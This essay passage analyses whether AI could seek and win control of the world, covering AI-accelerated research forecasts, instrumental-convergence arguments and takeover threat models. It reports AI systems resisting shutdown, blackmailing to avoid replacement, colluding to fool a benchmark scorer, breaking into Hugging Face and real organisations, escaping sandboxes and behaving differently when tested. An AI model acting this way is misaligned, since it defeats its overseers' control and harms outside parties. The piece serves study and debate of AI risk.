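Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, thinks a doubling in the pace of AI progress is much more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labour must speed up to produce that doubling. Software supplies only part of AI progress, so it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace by itself. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding better software, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the required speedup further. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

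Cotra writes that if that acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The squaring step depends on the assumption that thinking and compute can substitute for each other fairly well, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

Ramez Naam (2026) reads the same autumn's evidence very differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He looks at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real research work based on OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes. The figure based on Google's data is even shorter. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts required.

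An 80% threshold is harsh for research, where nobody can do some tasks, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The two findings can also both be true. A researcher who knows which jobs the agents do well can get a lot of extra work done with them even if they fail at most long, messy assignments. But that speed-up depends on the researcher, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would do alone.

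The measured acceleration is substantial but smaller than the leap Forethought's model predicted. Cotra's figure of a two- to threefold speed-up amounts to between one and about one and a half doublings, while the model's initial eightfold speed-up amounts to three. METR found about two years of progress in one year, while Forethought's headline result was three or more.

### What do the forecasters expect?

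In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. The group's model, with Lifland's settings, gave 26% and 43%. Lifland's estimates were higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and because a company with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

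In the model's median case, better research taste can't sustain an explosion by itself, because each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. So although Lifland takes a fast takeoff very seriously, he thought it was more likely than not to take a year or more, counting from a point before AI can do all the research.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Kwa objects that changing a single uncertain parameter in the larger model can move its forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kwa's model, AI does a growing share of research tasks and people do the rest. Automating half of the tasks makes research labour twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating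 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Kwa assumed that between 25% and 50% of tasks were automated in January 2026, and the median simulation passes 99% in 2032.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up would put Anthropic at 90% by the autumn of 2026, much sooner than Kwa's central guesses. Either Cotra's estimate is too high or Anthropic was years ahead of Kwa's model. The model can't show how fast a takeoff would be, because it assumes AI never does all of the research and leaves out superhuman research taste.

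The AI Futures Project revised its dates repeatedly during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder forward by more than a year, because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. After METR published its assessment, the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of that result had been less than 4% in even its most aggressive forecast, made under three months earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

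| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Kwa, for METR | AI does over 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
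| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute is the outlier. It polled its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and its superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Both medians assume that the milestone arrives this century. Some of the gap comes from the milestone, since one occupation that is hard for AI is enough to delay it, and some from the date of the poll, which came before METR's assessment. But the panel clearly expects ability to spread much more slowly from programming to everything else.

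Neither group's record is reassuring. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. On the other side, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the group's best-known scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75%. It's hard to put much weight on a date that forecasters move by years because of one heavily redacted document.

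### Evidence from before the leap

Most of the 2026 revisions concern when AI will take over AI research. Minsky's claim, in its modern form, is about what happens after that. All the evidence so far comes from laboratories where people still choose the problems and decide what to build.

That evidence gives the theory some support, because a fast takeoff would look much less likely if companies had run three agent-workdays for every human one and progress had not sped up at all. The doubling also makes a large initial speed-up more believable, and that speed-up produces most of the leap in Forethought's model.

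The record is much weaker evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating. So far, AI has helped while the supply of chips and staff was also growing. Full automation would remove the delays that people cause, but far more researchers would be competing for the same machines. The doubled pace of 2026 is compatible with *r*, the returns to research, being either above or below 1. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that little evidence about takeoff speed would arrive within the next year, because the main disputes were about how to model it. A year later, that is still mostly true.

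### People can slow it down

Forethought's calculation assumed that nobody would stop to check the new systems, but OpenAI stopped twice in 2026. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a training service and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, a pause it announced in August. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

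Pauses this short do little to slow progress over a year, and researchers can work around partial ones. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest line of models, because of possible hacking abilities. The chips allocated to Astra fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving work to other models.

Some of the people building the systems want stronger limits on AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If a six-month takeoff passed through four such models, the waits would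 add eight to twelve months and more than double its length.

A rule like that needs someone to notice when AI has begun to speed up research dangerously. Anthropic already has a threshold for this, and told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already passed its early-warning line.

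## Would such an AI want control at all?

A takeover requires a motive as well as ability, and a fast takeoff would supply only the ability. The modern argument for a motive centers on the claim that almost any aim, pursued competently enough, gives a machine reasons to gather resources, keep running and prevent people from interfering. Like Minsky's argument, it doesn't require the machine to crave power. Here, a system "wants" something if it reliably picks actions that bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

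### A factory with one goal

The argument goes back to *The basic AI drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, just to play more chess. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this pattern *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals converge on the same instruments, or means.

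Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise a factory's output. The argument then needs six premises.

1. The system plans. It predicts how many units each possible course of action would produce, and takes the best one.
2. Resources help. With more steel, electricity, money and computing power, the factory makes more.
3. Staying in operation helps. Say the plant makes 1,000 units a day, and the system sees a 10% chance that the managers will switch it off and leave the plant idle for a year. The expected loss is 36,500 units, so preventing the shutdown is worth anything up to that.
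4. Keeping the goal helps. If the managers changed the instruction to "run a quieter factory", output would fall, so by the system's present standard the change is a loss.
5. People are in the way. They own the steel, they can reach the switch and they can rewrite the goal. Control over them would secure everything in premises 2 to 4.
6. Nothing outweighs the extra units. The system has no other aim, such as obeying the managers, that counts for more.

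Premises 2 to 4 are close to common sense. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether real systems plan this single-mindedly and whether they would have other aims that restrain them.

The factory system values power only as a means. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Someone who loves power for its own sake will hold on to it when it is no longer useful, whereas the factory system would leave the managers alone if buying steel from them took fewer resources than overpowering them. But it would also never have enough power, because each additional unit it makes counts toward its goal.

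Omohundro expected AI systems to become planners of this kind because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and anyone who notices can take its money. A system able to redesign itself would remove such flaws and end up consistently maximising something. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves itself the effort of fixing them. A very capable AI might therefore keep relying on habits and rules of thumb, as people mostly do.

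A modest goal would seem to make an AI less likely to seek control. A system told to fill one order of 30,000 units has no use for a second factory. Bostrom replies that even an AI told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32. That holds only if checking sacrifices nothing else the AI cares about. Each further check adds almost no certainty, so even a slight preference for saving electricity, or for not annoying its managers, would lead it to stop.

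People who cite Bostrom often omit his qualification that the case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can gather resources very easily. An agent that lacks the technology to do so, or that faces equally strong competitors, may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile. So on this argument, Minsky's machine of average intelligence would have much less reason to seek control than the superintelligence it might become.

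### Is the will to dominate a product of evolution?

Many scientists think this worry confuses intelligence with a desire for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends have a separate source. Human ends come from natural selection, which is competitive, so human intelligence evolved alongside a desire to beat rivals and amass resources. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. An AI system has no ancestors that fought over mates or rank, so they argue that people who expect it to seize power are projecting primate psychology onto a machine.

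Pinker's second argument is against the factory type of case. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to weigh conflicting goals and to understand what an instruction means. It would therefore be odd for a machine smart enough to conquer the world to think its managers wanted it to do that to increase output. He thinks it would be just as odd for engineers smart enough to build such a machine to give it control of the world without testing it first.

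The first argument is right that an AI need not want dominance for its own sake, and Bostrom agrees. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence need not care about rank. But the factory system doesn't care about rank either, and premises 2 to 5 still apply to it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point to LeCun in an online debate that followed the 2019 article, saying that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. LeCun answered that the robot would no longer have a reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

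That answer no longer relies on evolution. It includes the concession that a badly specified goal could be dangerous, and it depends on engineers not specifying one, as does Pinker's second argument. But developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, rather than writing its goals into it. The system may understand exactly what they meant and still pursue whatever the training reinforced.

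Evolution might also shape what AI systems do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can happen without biology wherever there is variation, inheritance and differences in how often each variant gets copied, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies and armies under pressure from competitors will keep whichever systems get results. If systems that cut corners, deceive people or make themselves hard to replace get better results, those traits will become more common in later generations.

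I'd put less weight on the word "natural" in the title, because people choose which systems to copy, and that looks more like breeding than like life in the wild. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are much more obedient. But breeders get only the traits they can see and choose to select for, and from outside, a system that ignores limits may look like one that works hard.

### What if nobody knows what it would want?

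Bostrom's argument is meant to work even if we know almost nothing about a superintelligence's final goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires picked at random, and asks which choices Sia is more likely to make.

He finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. To illustrate the last tendency, suppose one action leads to a single known outcome and another leads to a later choice among three others. If Sia ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that her favourite is among the three the second action offers.

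Gallow does not find a general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. If an AI's desires are random, its absence may serve them as well as its presence would. He concludes that convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

A defender of Bostrom can answer that resources are usually what keeps options open, so the tendency towards more choices also supports some of the missing goals. Gallow's assumption of random desires could understate or overstate an AI's interest in control, because nobody will build an AI that way. Companies want systems that get things done in the world, and steel and electricity are useful for such goals. But companies also want systems that do as they are told, and a random draw would almost never produce that. Counting possible goals therefore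 can't establish which goals training will give a particular AI.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but also considers systems whose objectives are limited in scope or time. An AI that cared only about its current task, or only about the next hour, would have no reason to pursue a ten-year plan to control the world. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a clearer exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that capable planning systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.

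An AI's aims could also turn out fairly human-like. Bostrom expected this mainly of software copied from a human brain, but language models learn from human writing and may pick up people's scruples along with their ambitions. Plenty of ambitious people never consider seizing the state, partly because they would fail and partly because they think it would be wrong. An AI with similar inhibitions would make premise 6 false, but some humans lack these inhibitions. Whether an AI would care about people enough to keep them safe is a separate question.

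### What AI systems have actually done

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested some of this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* by giving models a simple task and warning them that a shutdown was coming. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task, in some set-ups up to 97% of the time, even when told not to interfere. That looks like a small-scale example of premise 3. But when Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test, the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. At least in that version, the models seem to have been confused about which instruction took priority.

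In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies where they faced replacement or their assigned goal conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets. The scenarios left the models few other ways to avoid replacement or achieve their goal, so the results show what models might do in such situations but little about how often they would face them.

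The earlier evidence came from fictional scenarios, but in July 2026 some agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models and data. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

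OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many had received impossible tasks by accident, and they discovered that they could communicate while they were looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually communicated. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on any task. They didn't trust it because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they spent the following days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project, and about 700 agents joined in.

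METR found that the agents seemed to be trying to understand the scorer, though early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Some agents also wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure they could share. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and went ahead, though at least one refused. A discussion of the report on LessWrong, an online forum, quotes that agent's reasoning that the activity was malicious.

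Much of this fits instrumental convergence well. The agents gathered information, access and allies because these were useful for passing a test, and nobody had trained them to value Hugging Face's servers. Survival is an exception, since some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to gain information for the rest. A simple survival instinct would not produce that, but Bostrom had predicted in 2012 that software able to make exact copies of itself might care little about any one copy. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro's restatement of his own argument, also says that losing one copy matters less when there are many.

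Greenblatt also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even while they worked hard to deceive the scorer. That finding is based on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their actions, and METR had to rely on AI systems it describes as often unreliable to do much of the reading. The investigation also covered less than a week, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

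OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR's report uses OpenAI's name for it, the "highly-persistent internal model". The name is suggestive given Hendrycks's argument, because companies want persistence in an agent that works alone for days.

Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found a problem like OpenAI's. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In another July test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos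 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

### From 39% to 3%

Such conduct can change quickly from one model to the next. In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and published results from a sandbox, a closed test environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5.2 was also better at finding security flaws, so the rate did not fall because the model was less able to break out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an often critical review of Anthropic's safety documentation, tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment remains low.

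Mythos 5.2 may behave well because it detects when it is being tested. Models do act differently when they take a situation to be a test. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to examine Mythos 5.2, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

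A rough calculation suggests that suspicion of being tested doesn't explain all of the improvement. If Mythos 5.2 were exactly like Mythos 5, except that it never overstepped in the 43% of cases where it acted on such a suspicion, it would still overstep in 39% of the remaining 57%, or about 22% of all scenarios. That is seven times the actual figure. However, the 43% and 39% figures come from different tests, and a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary conversation. Most of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

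### From cheating on a test to ruling the world

The July incident is very weak evidence that today's AI seeks control of the world. The agents were much like a student who breaks into the examiner's office to learn the marking scheme, which shows contempt for the rules but no ambition to run the university. All the motives that METR and Greenblatt describe concern passing a benchmark, and a system that wants only a passing score has no reason to take over a government.

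It is much better evidence about premise 6. The agents understood their limits, but about 700 of the 1,200 gave those limits less weight than the score. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve, which many people then thought far-fetched. The harm that follows depends largely on the size of the task. An agent taking a test that lasts an afternoon breaks into whatever is relevant to the test. If a system with the same disposition ran a factory for ten years, the managers' off switch would be a possible obstacle to its task every day.

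Nobody has tested whether the disposition would carry over to bigger tasks. Companies are giving agents longer jobs, which makes LeCun's reassurance about the coffee robot less useful every year. But the drop from 39% to 3% suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away when they try, at least where they can measure it. The remaining 3% is about one scenario in 32, in tests built to tempt the model, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model oversteps in ordinary use. Still, a company that runs millions of copies would need a far lower rate before it could rule out an attempt by any of them. Whether many copies would act together is a separate question.

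I think an AI that seeks control is a real possibility, but I don't think the arguments show that it's the default. Such an AI would have to plan over long periods, have a goal with no natural end, and care too little about the limits people set. Developers have some say over each of these. The odds of success also matter. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) treats the decision as a comparison between what an AI expects from an attempted takeover and what it could get by behaving well. An AI would need a very strong reason to attempt a takeover that would probably fail, but might need only a slight one if it could win easily.

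## Could AI win control, and would it have to be superintelligent?

There are two main accounts of how an AI takeover could succeed. In the older one, a single superintelligent system gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. In the newer one, AI systems no smarter than people win because there are so many of them. If the newer account is right, a takeover wouldn't require the leap to genius that Minsky predicted.

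### One system far ahead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* popularized the older account and the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others combined. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, lists as a separate and crucial premise that a superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. Bostrom had in mind a system with superhuman ability in the fields that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking, invention and making money. If it was also superhuman at AI research, it could give itself any of these abilities it lacked.

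A leader gets this kind of advantage only if it pulls away before its rivals catch up. Bostrom argued that a takeoff lasting days would probably produce one winner, because two projects would rarely go through it at the same time, while a takeoff lasting decades would probably produce several. Minsky's prediction of months falls in between. In about 40% of the runs of Forethought's model, AI makes three years' worth of progress in four months. A company that started four months after the leader would then be three years of progress behind, when the same delay would normally leave it only four months behind. But if the leader slows down after its burst, as it does under the model's central guesses, the second company has its own burst and closes most of the gap in another four months. The leader would have only those four months to turn better software into lasting control or to stop the second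 company.

How big a lead an AI would need depends on the world it is trying to dominate. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could have defeated the world of 2022 might fail against the world of 2032. A superintelligence would probably arrive after people had spent years using slightly weaker AI to repair software, guard networks and watch other AI systems.

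Better defences help only if people install them, though. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that programmers had already written but users had not yet received.

The EA Forum entry also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from later attacks too. The pets scenario requires domination, and an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to run what was left. Any survivors would then be on their own.

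### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could win control without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AI systems have only the abilities of a person who works remotely from a computer. He also assumes that they coordinate against people, and sets aside why they would.

His argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly five billion people of working age (Karnofsky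 says 5 to 10%), and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

That comparison understates the hours the copies could work. A copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, so 300 million of them would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees, or a quarter of the working-age population. Karnofsky also expects the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to fit more copies on each one. They could then acquire human allies, and computers that nobody else could switch off. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that most people would worry about that, even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth.

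Karnofsky's inputs come from a report that Cotra released in draft in 2020, which estimated, partly by comparison with the human brain, how much computing a human-level system would need. Karnofsky chose values that fit such a system arriving around 2036, and the number of copies changes in proportion to either value. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026, which is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. A training run of that size would give 160,000 copies by the same calculation. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, training runs would take nearly five years to reach Karnofsky's figure.

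But AI companies now own far more chips than a single training run uses, so it makes more sense to count the chips directly. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* speculatively estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers on tasks that AI could already do. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the world's new hardware could run. They start from projected shipments between 2025 and 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips.

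| Estimate | Hardware | Copies or agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The compute that trained the first human-level system, used for a year | About 300 million |
| The same sum with 2026's largest known training run | As above | 160,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | One company like OpenAI | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | OpenAI | 20 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, best models | World production, 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million |
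| Li and Bye, 2026, cheaper models | World production, 2025 to 2027 | 1.9 billion |

Karnofsky's headcount therefore looks realistic within a few years for all the world's AI combined, but on the central estimates no single developer is close to it. The gap could shrink quickly, because the capacity to run agents is growing much faster than raw computing power, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, 20 million agents would become 300 million in under two years. These are counts of today's agents, though, which can't do everything a remote worker can. Systems that could might each need much more computing power, which *Counting AGIs* (2024) treats as the main uncertainty. If human-level AI is expensive to run at first, the world just after its arrival would be "virtually unchanged". If it is cheap, a hundred million copies as productive as typical American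 workers would be roughly like doubling the US workforce.

### Power stations, chips and factories

All of these copies would run on hardware that people build, power and repair. The world's AI chips in January 2026 were equivalent to just over 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, The Decoder reported, and needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, enough for ten of Karnofsky's copies. His 300 million copies would have needed about twice as many AI chips as the world had, and about four times as much electricity as New York City uses.

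People could find hardware on that scale easily. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so about twenty like it would have held the entire January stock. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American and Chinese governments could therefore, in principle, switch most of it off.

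Karnofsky accepts that the off switch would make things harder for the AIs, but doubts that it would stop them. He suggests that they could rent servers through human allies, or appear to work for a company while using its machines for their own ends, and that a huge population might fit into a fairly small space. The 2026 figures make that last suggestion hard to believe. At January's rate of power use, an ordinary-looking ten-megawatt building could run about 150,000 of the AI copies he describes, which is enough for a formidable secret research institute but not for a rival civilisation. Using a company's machines unnoticed would also be difficult while chips are scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so paying customers would soon notice if a large share of the chips were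 diverted.

Governments could make the problem worse. If they come to see human-level AI as decisive in war, they will want to protect it from foreign attack, perhaps in fortified sites with their own power supply and a small, isolated staff. These defenses may also make it hard for the governments themselves to shut the sites down.

Chips also wear out, and replacing them takes a long chain of mines, chemical plants and specialised factories. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, notes that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. If a country with China's industry is vulnerable to such disruptions, a newly independent group of AI systems would be far more vulnerable.

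Dependence on human workers doesn't necessarily rule out an AI takeover. The usual argument is that rulers have always depended on the people they rule, and an AI wouldn't need to replace electricians if it could pay, deceive or threaten them. This control would be weaker, though, because people could break it by refusing to work. The AI would also have a reason to keep those workers alive until robots could replace them.

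### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

Many companies and several governments have advanced AI, and each has reasons to stop the others from gaining control. An AI that tried to take over might therefore face other AIs that were nearly as capable and had the support of the police and the army and the use of most of the world's chips. This is a serious problem for the idea that a single AI would take control, unless the leading AI stayed ahead long enough to do it.

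Karnofsky thinks a balance of power would do little to protect people from the threat he describes. If AI systems everywhere have aims that conflict with people's, and are willing to cooperate, then the total number of AIs matters more than how many companies own them. The logic is sound, but it depends on systems with different developers, and perhaps different aims, trusting one another to share what they gain. People might also be able to offer some of these systems a better deal than other AIs could.

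Even a stable balance of power among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people. The European powers kept one another in check for much of the nineteenth century and still divided Africa among themselves. At least some of the powerful AI systems would have to act in people's interests, and whether they did would depend on their goals.

Competition between countries adds another danger. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might steal the rival's technology, sabotage it or go to war, and would have little time to check the safety of whatever it built in response. Karnofsky's scenario barely covers the politics of the years before human-level AI arrives, which would probably determine who controlled the chips, how well the sites were defended and whether governments could still cooperate against a common threat.

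### Does intelligence bring power?

Bostrom's account assumes that a large enough advantage in intelligence gives control over everything else. People often support this by pointing out that humans dominate chimpanzees. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that human dominance does not come from individual intelligence alone. One person in a forest, without tools, language or anything learned from others, isn't much of a threat to chimpanzees. Humans became powerful by accumulating knowledge over thousands of years and working together in large groups. The cleverest people also rarely run countries, and no amount of intelligence would help with some tasks, such as predicting the toss of a fair coin.

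Grace therefore doubts that superhuman AI would inevitably outcompete people. This objection is strong against a single, isolated AI genius but much weaker against the population of AIs that Karnofsky describes. If power comes from numbers and shared knowledge, millions of copies that can read one another's notes would start in a strong position. They would still lack much of what gives people power over others, such as legal ownership, public office and people's habit of obeying them.

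Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, draw a related distinction between what AI can do and what effect it has. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless people found better ways to run them. They reject the view that superintelligence would simply remove such bottlenecks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even a technology as transformative as electricity is "normal" in this sense, and that people should stop picturing AI as a separate species.

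Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task, and an AI would have no chance to practise it.

The bottleneck argument works best for things that need permission. A hospital has to approve a new drug before its patients benefit, and a power company has to connect an AI to the grid before the AI can run it. But computer criminals don't wait for permission to run their software. Slow institutions can even help an attacker, because people remain vulnerable while they wait for fixes, as the Firefox users did. Institutions would obstruct an AI much more if it tried to govern than if it tried to do damage, because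 running a seized power grid still takes crews who know the lines and are willing to turn up.

Large numbers of AI copies would also need organising. A company that suddenly hired a million people would spend months working out who should do what, and most of them would get in one another's way. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that human-level AI does not offer the prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Copies might manage one another better than people do, since they share the same training and can exchange information quickly, but this is a guess, because AI agents have not yet formed organisations nearly that large.

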